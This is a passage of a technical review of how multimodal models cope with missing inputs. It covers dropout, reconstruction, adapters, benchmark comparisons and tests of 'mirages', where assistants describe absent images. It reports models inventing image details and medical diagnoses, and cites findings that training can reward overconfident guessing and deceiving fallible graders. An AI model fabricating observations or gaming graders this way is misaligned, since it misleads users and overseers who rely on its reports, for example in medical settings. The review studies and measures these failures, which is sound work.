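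Dropping each input independently can also produce unrealistic combinations of missing inputs. If a hospital does blood tests and ECGs at the same visit, patients who miss the visit have neither, but dropping each input with probability 0.1 would remove both only 1% of the time. It is better to sample whole patterns of missing inputs at about the frequencies expected in use, and to sample rare but important patterns more often than they occur.

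A model also can't learn from random dropping what a real gap implies. For example, a skipped lactate test suggests that the result would have been normal. Records with natural gaps preserve such clues, so they should stay in the training set with their real masks. Dropout can then remove more inputs from them.

Zeros and a learned vector can have much the same effect once a model has trained with its placeholder, as the MMAudio result suggests. If the first layer multiplies the features by a matrix W, a learned placeholder c always adds the same vector, Wc. Zeros add nothing, but if the layer also receives the mask that marks missing inputs, the mask's weights can add a fixed vector too. A transformer can also work without a placeholder, because an attention mask can make it ignore the empty positions.

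### Reconstructing the missing input

Reconstruction estimates the missing input from the others, whereas dropout teaches the model to answer without it. The crudest method copies the missing part from a similar example. Wu and colleagues point out that many such methods look for an example with the same label, which works only in training, because in use the label is what the system is trying to predict. Nearest-neighbour search doesn't need the label, but it takes a lot of memory and computation.

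IMDer generates the missing input with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The available inputs guide each step, so the result should be consistent with them. This takes a lot of computation because the diffusion model has to run many times for each example.

Masked Modality Projection (MMP), proposed by Nezakati and colleagues, predicts only the tokens that the missing input would have produced. During training, it drops a random set of inputs, as modality dropout does. It summarises each input in eight learned tokens, uses cross-attention to relate the summary of a missing input to those of the available ones, and predicts the full set of missing tokens from the result. The training loss is the sum of the usual task loss and an alignment loss, which measures how far the predicted tokens are from the real ones. The real tokens are available because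 the input was present before MMP dropped it.

On FMB without the colour image, MMP scored 51.73 and plain dropout scored 39.66. With both images, MMP scored 60.03 and plain dropout scored 54.11. Dropout also contributed to MMP's results, since the segmentation models started from weights already trained with it.

A reconstruction is a guess based on the other inputs, so it adds no information about the case at hand. The system, or a person using it, may mistake it for an observation. Suppose the probability of pneumonia is 60% based on a clinical note alone, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A generator then produces an X-ray to fit the note. If the classifier counts that image as separate evidence of equal strength, the odds become 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, and the probability rises to 69%. The increase is unjustified because the system has counted the note twice.

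The correct calculation averages over all the X-rays that the patient might plausibly have:

P(disease | note) = average of P(disease | note, X-ray) over X-rays consistent with the note

A system can approximate this by generating several images and averaging the predictions. If the predictions differ widely, the real scan is probably worth getting. A single reconstruction doesn't show how much the predictions vary, and it usually shows what is typical for such a note, so an unexpected fracture won't appear.

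Training the whole model on its own reconstructions, as MMP does, reduces the risk because the later layers can learn how much weight to give them. Feeding generated images to a classifier trained only on real ones is riskier. In either case, the mask should still mark the input as missing, and a reconstructed scan should never enter a patient's record as if it were real.

Reconstruction makes the most sense when the inputs overlap heavily and there are many complete examples to learn from. A colour photo and a depth map of the same room share most of their outlines, but an X-ray is much harder to predict from a blood test.

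### Separating what inputs share from what only one holds

ShaSpec, the method in *Multi-modal Learning with Missing Modality via Shared-Specific Feature Modelling* (2023), learns one set of features for what the inputs have in common and another for what is particular to each. When an input is missing, the model uses the shared features from the others in its place. In one experiment, the training data had images for every example but sound for only 5%, and the model received only images at test time. ShaSpec reached 93.33% accuracy, slightly above the 92.89% of the next best method.

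Nguyen, Kamboj and Do (2025), in *Robult*, start from a formula that explains the limits of the approach. It splits the information that the inputs carry about the answer into three parts:

total = redundancy + unique information + synergy

Redundancy is information that several inputs each provide, unique information comes from only one input, and synergy is information available only when inputs are combined. If an X-ray is missing, for example, the model loses the X-ray's unique information and any synergy that depended on it. Features shared across inputs can recover only the redundant information.

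Robult trains each input's shared features to match those of the fused model. On its own, this tends to erase what is unique to each input, so Robult adds a second loss that requires the shared and input-specific features together to reconstruct the input's original features. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the second loss, the F1 score for judging sentiment from video alone fell from 0.593 to 0.485.

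The training examples had all their inputs, but only 5% had labels. On Food-101, Robult identified 43.5% of dishes from text alone and 41.5% from images alone, compared with 32.1% and 29.6% for models built for a single input. This is a good reason to consider Robult when labels are scarce, but it is weaker evidence for teams with plenty of labels, who may find that a single-input model does just as well.

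### Prompts, adapters and separate models

The simplest alternative to a single robust model is to train a separate model for each combination of available inputs. Each model is easy to test, and none has to handle a missing input. But M inputs have 2ᴹ − 1 combinations, so two inputs need three models, four need 15 and ten need 1,023. Developers can instead use prompts or adapters, which change only a small part of one model for each combination.

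Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Prompting with Missing Modalities for Visual Recognition*, freeze a large transformer and learn a few extra vectors, called prompts, for each pattern of gaps. The system adds the prompts for "image only", say, whenever the text is missing. The learned part is less than 1% of the model's size, so the method suits teams that can't afford to retrain the whole model. (Confusingly, *Deep Correlated Prompting for Visual Recognition with Missing Modalities* (2024) also abbreviates this method as MMP, though it has nothing to do with Masked Modality Projection.)

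Jang, Wang and Kim (2023), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Prompting With Missing Modalities*, object that the number of prompts grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and that the method becomes unreliable when the pattern of missing inputs in use differs from that in training. They instead learn one prompt per input and push the prompts towards right angles to each other so that each holds distinct information.

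The tests of Robult included Lee and colleagues' prompts, which scored 43.2% on Food-101 with both inputs but only 15.1% with text alone and 11.1% with images alone. Training with only 5% of the labels may partly explain these results. Using training examples with no missing inputs may also have contributed, since prompts designed for missing inputs need such examples to learn from.

Reza, Prater-Bennette and Asif (2023), in *Robust Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities via Parameter-Efficient Adaptation*, use adapters, which are small adjustments between the layers of a frozen model. Each feature h becomes

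h′ = γ·h + β

where the system learns one set of scales γ and shifts β for each combination of inputs. Again, this adds less than 1% to the model's size. When every input arrives, the system switches the adapters off, so accuracy on complete cases can't fall. That makes adapters a good choice for a model that is already in use and performs well on complete inputs.

Nezakati et al. and Reza et al. both used CMNeXt as the base model on NYUDv2, so four remedies can be compared. The scores are mIoU, and the ordinary training row comes from Nezakati et al.

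| Training | Colour and depth | Colour only | Depth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.30 | 51.05 | 6.01 |
| Modality dropout | 51.12 | 48.80 | 29.79 |
| Masked Modality Projection | 53.81 | 52.04 | 41.08 |
| Adapters | 56.30 | 52.82 | 36.72 |
| Separate models | 56.30 | 52.18 | 33.49 |

Ordinary training does so badly with depth alone because CMNeXt treats the colour image as its main input and the others as supplements. The adapters beat even the separate models here, perhaps because they build on what the base model learned from both inputs. But on MFNet, another dataset of colour and thermal images, a separate model did better with the thermal image alone, scoring 53.34 to the adapters' 50.89.

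### Comparing elaborate methods with a simple one

Most of these results come from the people who proposed the methods, who have more reason to tune their own model than its rivals. In *Fusion or Confusion?* (December 2025), Rheude, Eils and Wild reimplemented 19 multimodal methods, including IMDer, MMP and ShaSpec, and tested them on nine datasets under the same conditions. The other 16 methods aim to improve fusion in other ways.

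The simple method, SimBaMM, has one encoder per input and a transformer that combines their features. Its only mechanism for handling missing inputs is an attention mask that makes the transformer ignore them. Rheude and colleagues tuned SimBaMM's settings with 500 trial runs, then tuned each of the other methods with 100 more, starting from SimBaMM's settings. They trained and tested every method on five different splits of the data, never putting the same person in both the training and test sets.

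A statistical model combined the results across datasets and estimated the probability that each method would beat SimBaMM by more than one percentage point on a new dataset, lose by more than one, or roughly tie. No method had a high probability of winning. The best, Coupled Mamba, had a 30% probability of winning and a 67% probability of tying, and it took about 17 times as long to train. With a threshold of half a point, its probability of winning rises to 64%, so it may be slightly better than SimBaMM. SimBaMM didn't reliably beat the best single-input model either. It had a 53% probability of winning and a 41% probability of losing.

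This analysis leaves out IMDer, MMP and ShaSpec, so the evidence on missing inputs comes from the scores. Four of the datasets are medical. HAIM has blood tests and X-rays, Symile adds ECGs, and the task in both is to predict ten diagnoses. INSPECT has CT scans and health records, which are used to detect blood clots in the lungs. UK Biobank, a study of about half a million people in Britain, has 23 inputs, and the task is to predict death within ten years. The table shows AUROC for the methods that handle missing data.

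| Method | HAIM | Symile | INSPECT | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDer | 0.690 | 0.627 | 0.639 | 0.797 |
| MMP | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.629 | 0.798 |
| ShaSpec | 0.686 | 0.582 | 0.635 | 0.797 |
| SimBaMM, one token per input | 0.656 | 0.593 | 0.638 | 0.796 |
| SimBaMM, several tokens | 0.660 | 0.626 | – | – |

On three of the datasets, SimBaMM is within about 0.003 of the best score. On HAIM, IMDer is ahead by 0.030. Scores there varied by around 0.02 between runs, so the lead could be chance, but it is too large to dismiss. IMDer took 203 seconds per pass through the Symile training data, compared with 15 for SimBaMM. On Symile, the four methods performed similarly at every share of missing inputs that Rheude and colleagues tested.

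These datasets may not be a hard enough test. On Symile, the ECG alone scored 0.496, which is no better than guessing, and the X-ray alone scored 0.645, slightly above SimBaMM's best score with all three inputs (0.643). If an input doesn't improve the score, removing it can't test how well a method copes with missing inputs. UK Biobank is more informative because combining inputs helped. SimBaMM scored 0.796 with all 23 inputs, compared with 0.756 for the best single input. When Rheude and colleagues reduced the dataset to 16 inputs, MMP scored slightly higher than SimBaMM (0.772 against 0.766).

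Rheude and colleagues also criticise how researchers have tested IMDer. Under the instructions in its public code, users start from weights trained on the complete dataset, then continue training on the same data with some inputs removed. The model has therefore already learned from the inputs that are supposedly missing. A hospital where a third of patients never had an X-ray couldn't train a model this way, so the results may be too optimistic. To avoid this problem, they decided before training which inputs would be missing, and kept that selection fixed.

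The criticism is right if the training records are incomplete. But if a team has complete records and expects gaps only when the model is in use, it can legitimately pretrain on everything. Modality dropout uses the complete records too, since each new mask reveals inputs that an earlier one hid. SimBaMM's gaps are permanent, so its results don't directly test modality dropout. They show that a well-tuned model with an attention mask can learn from data with such gaps about as well as more elaborate methods do.

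Flawed tests can create large apparent gains. Rheude and colleagues checked the original code for two of the fusion methods, DGL and ARL, on Crema-D, a dataset of acted emotional speech. The code put the same speakers in the training and test sets and used test results to choose the final model. Correcting both errors lowered accuracy from 77.48% to 67.3% for DGL and from 76.61% to 65.9% for ARL.

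Rheude and colleagues acknowledge that starting every search from SimBaMM's settings could favour SimBaMM, although a full search for one rival didn't change its ranking. They also acknowledge leaving out vision-language models, early fusion and methods that depend on large-scale pretraining, so the result doesn't carry over to assistants.

It is still hard to reconcile with the segmentation results, where MMP beat plain dropout by as much as 12 points. One possible explanation is that colour, depth and thermal images of the same scene line up pixel by pixel, so one predicts another far better than a blood test predicts an X-ray. Another is that the dropout models were poorly tuned. They lost 3 to 9 points on complete inputs, while ModDrop lost nothing and Sui and colleagues' retraining with and without images lost less than one point. A team considering an elaborate method can find out which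 explanation applies to its own data by tuning plain dropout as thoroughly as the elaborate method.

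## Testing whether an assistant admits that an image is missing

Unlike a classifier, an assistant can say that no image arrived. The basic test is easy to run, since the tester only has to ask about a picture without attaching one and read the reply. Results vary widely, partly because models differ and partly because testers phrase their questions and grade the replies differently.

### Two hundred questions without pictures

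*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Phantom-0, a test of 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, on subjects such as X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and handwritten notes. The model receives each question with no image and no hint that anything is missing. If a question could make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, the prompt adds "Answer based on the image."

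GPT-5 then reads each reply and judges whether it mentions a missing image or expresses uncertainty. The mirage rate is what remains:

mirage rate = 100% − share of replies that mention a missing image or express uncertainty

The models in the study included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and on average they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. They invented specific details. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate reading BYR 3342 and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed the features that supposedly identified it.

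Small changes to the prompt raised mirage rates. Evaluators often tell a model that it is a vision-language assistant and should base its statements on the visual evidence. With that instruction, most models had mirage rates of 90% to 100%. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. Models admitted that images were missing more often in the companies' chat apps than through the programming interface (API), but adding this line to a chat largely removed the difference. Software built around a model may insert such a line automatically, even when the upload has failed.

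The percentages are rough. With 200 questions, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and the rate for a single category can only change in steps of 10 points. The judge also doesn't check whether a reply describes an image. A refusal to give medical advice could count as a mirage if it doesn't mention the image, while an invented description that includes "probably" might not count. The jump between prompts is more trustworthy than any one model's rate because the same judge graded both sets of replies.

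### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that didn't exist. They repeated the request 200 times, with different random seeds, for each of five kinds of image (chest X-ray, brain MRI, ECG, pathology slide and skin photo). "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a severe type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

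*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the lean towards disease comes from training data. Images tend to be included because they show something noteworthy, so the image a model associates with a medical question is usually one of disease. The prompt may also have contributed, because it stated that there was one attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis", which presupposes something to diagnose. GPT-5 invented a normal chest X-ray when a Phantom-0 question asked whether the X-ray had any abnormal findings. Repeating the test with a prompt about a routine check-up would help to separate the two explanations. Until then, the lean towards disease is a finding about one model and one prompt. An invented normal result could do more harm than an invented melanoma, since a doctor is less likely to follow it up.

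### How a mirage differs from a hallucination

Asadi and colleagues call it a mirage when a model describes an image it was never given. They distinguish this from an ordinary hallucination, in which the model adds false details to something real, such as a dog to a photo of an empty park.

The distinction matters in practice because a mirage can be correct. If most patients who get a chest X-ray don't have pneumonia, a model that reports "no pneumonia" without an X-ray will usually be right. Comparing answers with the truth would therefore miss many mirages, but a program that checks whether a file arrived would catch them.

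But the boundary between a mirage and an ordinary hallucination is unclear. Ahmed and colleagues also count answers from a black square or the wrong patient's scan as mirages, although the model did receive an image in both cases. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) applies the term even to some replies given with the correct image in place. Asadi and colleagues give an essay with made-up citations as one example of an ordinary hallucination, even though the cited documents, like the image in a mirage, never existed. So the distinction can describe what the model received, but it doesn't show that a different process produced the answer.

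The main evidence for a different process comes from testing GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions. When Asadi and colleagues silently left out the images, the model did better in 23 of 30 categories than when they told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. It did worse in only five. They infer that the model works in a different mode when it responds as if an image is present. However, the guessing prompt also asked for a written explanation, and changes in wording can affect accuracy for many reasons besides a change of mode.

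### Why a model answers anyway

Standard training shows the model an image, a question and the right answer, and penalises it for giving that answer a low probability. Ahmed and colleagues work out how much a model loses if it ignores the image and otherwise does as well as it can:

extra loss = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here A is the answer, Q the question and V the image. H measures uncertainty, and I is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. For a yes-or-no question that the image always settles, ignoring the image raises the average loss by 0.693 nats if the text makes both answers equally likely. If the text already makes one answer 99% likely, the increase is only 0.056 nats, so the training loss is nearly the same whether or not the model uses the image.

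Training also rarely includes a question whose image is absent, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model would do in that case. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then averages over the images that the question makes likely:

P(answer | question, no image) = average of P(answer | question, image) over likely images

They assume this step without proving it, but it fits examples such as the houseplant that Gemini 3 Pro "identified" as a fiddle-leaf fig. A good classifier should average like this when an X-ray is missing, but it is a mistake to present the result as something the model saw.

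Later training can make this worse by rewarding correct answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't see an image" both earn 0. Guessing can then never do worse than admitting the problem. If a wrong answer instead costs λ points, a guess with probability p of being right pays only when

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which means p > λ / (1 + λ)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should guess only when it is more than 50% sure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states more generally that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because they earn a high reward when this succeeds.

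### Looking for mirages inside the model

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages arise in two ways. With a "spurious image", the question evokes a false picture inside the model, which answers as if it could see it. With a "textual bias", the model infers a likely answer from the wording alone. If they are right, removing verbal clues from questions would reduce mirages caused by textual bias but not those caused by spurious images.

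They looked for traces of mirages in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, while the image was present. Nobody can tell from such a reply whether the model really used the image, so they ran each question with and without it and labelled the reply by comparing the two runs:

- Mirage-like: both runs gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts).
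- Non-mirage-like: the run without the image said that the image was missing or that it couldn't answer.
- Ambiguous: the run without the image produced a mirage, but the answer or wording differed. They left these cases out.

This rule can mislabel good behaviour. If the text already points to the right answer, a model that uses the image properly will give the same answer both times, and the rule may count its reply as mirage-like.

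Ben-Levi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each question four times. They kept pairs in which one wording led to a mirage-like reply and another wording, about the same image, did not. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that use the tested model's internal activations to predict whether its reply is mirage-like. The table gives the probes' accuracy on balanced test sets, where guessing would score 50%.

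| What the classifier received | Ovis | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the reply | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| Activations with the image | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Difference between activations with and without the image | 91.8% | 77.4% |

The activations predicted the label 7 to 9 points better than the words did, so they seem to contain information that the wording doesn't reveal. But the word classifier used naive Bayes, a very simple method, and a better classifier might narrow the gap. The scores in the last row are less impressive than they look because that probe uses the run without the image, which also helped determine the labels. Part of its accuracy may therefore come from recovering the labelling rule.

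The evidence for two separate mechanisms is thinner. The probes did best on VQA-RAD, a set of short radiology questions with few verbal clues. Ben-Levi and colleagues measured how much the question text helps with a "prior harnessing index":

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was −0.41 on VQA-RAD and 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so reading the question typically multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 0.7 and 3.3 respectively. The paper infers that VQA-RAD mirages come mostly from spurious images and that those on the other benchmarks are a mixture. If so, restricting the other benchmarks to questions that seem to need the image should have made mirages easier to detect, but detection accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. The paper concludes that people and models need images for different things. That may be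 true, but the theory is left with less support.

The study also has no causal test. Ben-Levi and colleagues didn't change the activations to see whether the model started or stopped inventing images, and they present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by strengthening or suppressing the suspected pattern in a run without an image, where the reply shows whether a mirage occurred.

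### Whether models know what they are missing

An assistant can also mislead by treating incomplete evidence as enough, even when nobody has falsely claimed that an image is attached. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested this with prompts that mostly did not mention the withheld input. In one task, a model reads a film's plot and names the film's genres. In the same reply, it states what it would answer if it also had the poster, and whether the plot alone is sufficient. The researchers then supply both the plot and the poster and check whether the answer changes.

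The study tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on four tasks, withholding each of two inputs in turn. In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and withheld input, answers changed more often than the models had predicted. In the other two, no answers changed. The table gives the medians.

| Task | Predicted changes | Actual changes |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres, from plot and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
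| Parity of a function, from text and picture | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network, from text and picture | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions, from two sets of cameras | 1.8% | 28.7% |

These gaps overstate the problem, because a model that has to name one future answer should name the most likely one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the genres will stay the same and a 10% chance of each of seven other lists. "No change" is the best prediction, even though it will be wrong 70% of the time.

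The models' statements about sufficiency are better evidence. On the film task, when a model said that its input was insufficient, the missing input changed its answer in a median of 77.6% of cases. But models had flagged only 13.9% of all the cases in which the answer changed. On the driving questions, they had flagged 58.6%, although that task has only 55 questions. Javadov and colleagues call the unflagged cases "silent sufficiency failures".

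The prompt explains part of the result, because it told models that repeating an answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing this hint for two models raised the rate at which they predicted a change on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%, still far below the actual rate for the full set of models. The strict scoring mattered less, since counting similar genre lists as the same answer lowered the median rate of actual changes only from 70.1% to 62.9%. Most runs had reasoning switched off, but two small models gave much the same results with it on.

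For someone building a system, "I need the other input" is therefore worth acting on, while "this is enough" is weak evidence.

### Rewarding a model for admitting it

When OpenAI trained GPT-5, it gave the model some tasks that were partly or completely impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. Some of these tasks involved tools that returned errors. Others were user requests that lacked something essential, such as the image a question was about, because OpenAI had removed it. The training data therefore included the case that, according to Ahmed and colleagues, standard training leaves out.

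OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and measured the share of responses that its grader classified as deceptive. It also measured this share for two other kinds of obstacle.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---|---|
| CharXiv without images | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with obstacles | 47% | 17% |

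All three tests closely resemble the training tasks, so they are weak evidence of how the model handles other kinds of missing information. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable questions, the share that the model correctly declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%.

GPT-5 had already been through this training when Asadi and colleagues tested it, and they still found frequent mirages. Both results can be right because the tests differ. A chart question often depends on details of that chart, whereas "identify this bird" has an easy default answer. The 9% figure is for the reasoning version of GPT-5, while some of the GPT models tested on Phantom-0 had reasoning switched off. OpenAI also defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. If a model's private reasoning describes the same imaginary chart as its reply, a grader applying this definition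 strictly might not call the reply deceptive, but the Phantom-0 judge would count it as a mirage. Testing one model on both sets of questions, with the same settings and both graders, would show which differences matter.

The improvement was also fragile. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was at first more likely than earlier models to invent answers when images were missing. OpenAI traced part of this to prompts with strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer". The model followed the format, which left it no way to report that the image was missing. Developers who need structured output can avoid this conflict by reserving a value or a separate field for "input missing".

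The same document estimates that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, counting every kind of deception. This figure reveals little about missing images, because failed uploads are probably a tiny share of conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) likewise estimates deception from representative conversations. It also notes that, in health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 and was worse at asking when information might be missing. A new version can get worse at asking for missing information while improving at other things, so it makes sense to rerun a missing-image test at every release.

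### Results on newer models

In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the images from 1,116 chemistry, biology and materials science questions and put the questions to 28 models, several of them released since mid-2026. The table shows how often selected models said that the image was missing and withheld an answer.

| Model | Admitted the image was missing |
|---|---|
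| Grok 4.7 | 51.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% |

The average across all 28 models was 9.2%. The other responses were not all mirages, because the prompt asked for an answer and a reply such as "there is no image, but my guess is B" counted as one. Some questions can also be answered from clues in the text. The Claude results are especially hard to interpret because safety filters blocked some replies, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 500 of the questions even when it had the images. The table is therefore a poor ranking of honesty. Even so, the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two newer OpenAI models is large, and all three models were given the same questions and graded by the same rule.

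GPT-6 Astra also seems to have been selective about when it declined. Without images, it got 19.9% of all the questions right and can't have answered more than 52% of them, so at least 38% of its answers were right. Gemini 4 Argon answered nearly everything and got about 32% right. Astra may have declined mainly where the text helped least, although it may just be better at answering from text.

### False claims that an image is missing

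A model that always replied "I don't see an image" would get a perfect score on Phantom-0. A fair test therefore also includes the same questions with their images attached and measures how often the model wrongly declines to answer.

Ahmed and colleagues measured both errors. They paired each of 3,000 training questions with four images: the right one, a black one, and two wrong ones, one from the same field and one from a different field. They first trained the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model to match questions with the right images. Then they fine-tuned a small set of weights in the language model to answer when the image was right and decline in the other three cases.

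In 15 runs of this recipe across ten models, mirage rates on the invalid images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages from black images disappeared, and most of those that remained came from wrong images of the same type as the right one, such as another chest X-ray. The improvement came from the examples with invalid images, since general training in refusing did not have the same effect. A training loss that only rewarded the model for relying on the right image left mirage rates almost unchanged, so teaching a model to use images apparently doesn't teach it what to do without one.

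The training also made models sometimes decline when the image was valid. Across four training runs of the same model, differing only in their random seed, the rate of false refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25%. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often images go missing. Suppose one request in 1,000 loses its image, training lowers the mirage rate from 80% to 10%, and the original model never refused wrongly. In 1,000 requests, the training prevents 0.7 mirages on average. With a false refusal rate of 3.5%, it also causes about 35 unnecessary refusals, or 50 for every mirage it prevents. At 25%, it causes about 350 for every mirage it prevents. That might still be worthwhile for diagnosing cancer, but probably not for captioning holiday photos.

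Training on black images may also not prepare a model for other kinds of missing input, because a black square still gives it image tokens to process, whereas a failed upload may give it none. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes a version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, fine-tuned to tell video from sound, that learned to answer "none of the above" to visual questions when the video frames were black. It scored 0% when the sound was removed instead, so each kind of input needs its own test.

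### Checks at run time

The simplest safeguard is to check the files before the model runs and stop the request if an expected image is missing or won't open. The prompt should state the number of files received, never the number expected, because adding "Number of attachments: 1" raised mirage rates.

A file check can't show whether an image is the right one. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) proposes a detector that labels each image as related to the question, unrelated, or blank, and lets the model answer only if the image is related. Its "mirage rate" is the share of all requests in which an unsuitable image gets through. Three quarters of the test images were unsuitable, so a detector that lets everything through would score 75%. One that scores 6% lets through 8% of the unsuitable images. If only 1% of a hospital's images were unsuitable, the same detector would have a mirage rate of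 0.08%. These rates can't be compared with those on Phantom-0, where every question lacks its image.

Another approach is to run the model twice, with and without the image, and compare the answers. If they match, the image may have had no influence. Asadi and colleagues describe a system for heart diagnosis in which a coordinating program compares each model's answers with those it gives when the question is reworded and when the image is removed. They report that this reduced the whole system's mirage rate to zero without harming diagnostic accuracy, although the individual models still produced mirages.

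Comparing a model's answers with and without the image would raise many false alarms if used alone. Suppose 90% of a clinic's X-rays are normal, and the model always says "normal" when it has no image. Even if it read every X-ray perfectly, its answers with and without the image would match 90% of the time. Comparing probabilities is more informative, because a real scan might raise the probability of "normal" from 90% to 99% without changing the answer. Trying several unrelated images as well would show whether the answer depends on this particular scan, though each extra run adds cost and delay.

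Having several AI agents check one another's work also helps only partly. Madhusudhan and colleagues found that such systems abstained more often than single models but were somewhat less accurate. Agents that passed work along a chain did at least as well as agents that went back and forth, which suggests that the main problem was the models' poorly calibrated confidence and that longer deliberation wouldn't fix it.

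## Checking whether a benchmark score depends on the image

A mirage can be correct, and a benchmark that scores only final answers counts it as a success. A high score on questions about images therefore doesn't prove that the model used the images. The model may have used general knowledge, such as the rough height of a refrigerator, recalled a question from its training data, or learned which answers are most common in the benchmark. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the answer is "2" for more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video.

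### Accuracy without the images

Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the images or video. The prompts stayed the same, so they still referred to an image. The "mirage score" is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images or video. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

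The paper also reports that, for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Counts elsewhere in the paper contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, the model answered 32.1% of questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of almost 37 points.

A high mirage score reflects the benchmark more than the model. If a patient's history gives away the diagnosis, even a model that reads X-rays excellently will score nearly as well without the X-ray. Experts can't reliably spot such questions by reading them. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) used 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, where guessing would give 20%. Replacing all four wrong options with options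 from other questions lowered its score without images to 20.0%, so the clue was apparently in the original set of options.

A low score without images can mislead too. GPT-4o got only 3.4% of the same questions right because it often refused to answer, which is the correct behaviour. Testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers. A low score may also mean that the model handles text alone badly. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that LLaVA, a vision-language model built on the language model Vicuna, did worse than Vicuna on questions that never had images.

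### Correcting for chance

The mirage score gives a model credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with probability c of being right. Its accuracy is then

A = k + (1 − k)·c, so k = (A − c) / (1 − c)

Dividing the k without images by the k with images gives

corrected mirage score = (A₀ − c) / (A₁ − c)

where A₀ is the accuracy without images and A₁ the accuracy with them. The correction matters most for yes-or-no questions. A model that scores 80% with images and flips a coin without them has a mirage score of 0.63, although the text told it nothing. Its corrected score is 0.

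On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of questions correctly without images (829 of 1,730) and 76.0% with them, a ratio of 0.63. The version that Asadi and colleagues describe has four options per question, so the chance rate c is 25% and the corrected score is 22.9 / 51.0 = 0.45. The table applies the same calculation to the nine pairs for which they give counts. The two medical and biological benchmarks have five options, so c is 20% for them.

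| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
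| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The average falls from 0.63 to 0.47. That is still a lot of accuracy without images, but the newest of the three models depends on the images far more than the headline figure of 70–80% suggests.

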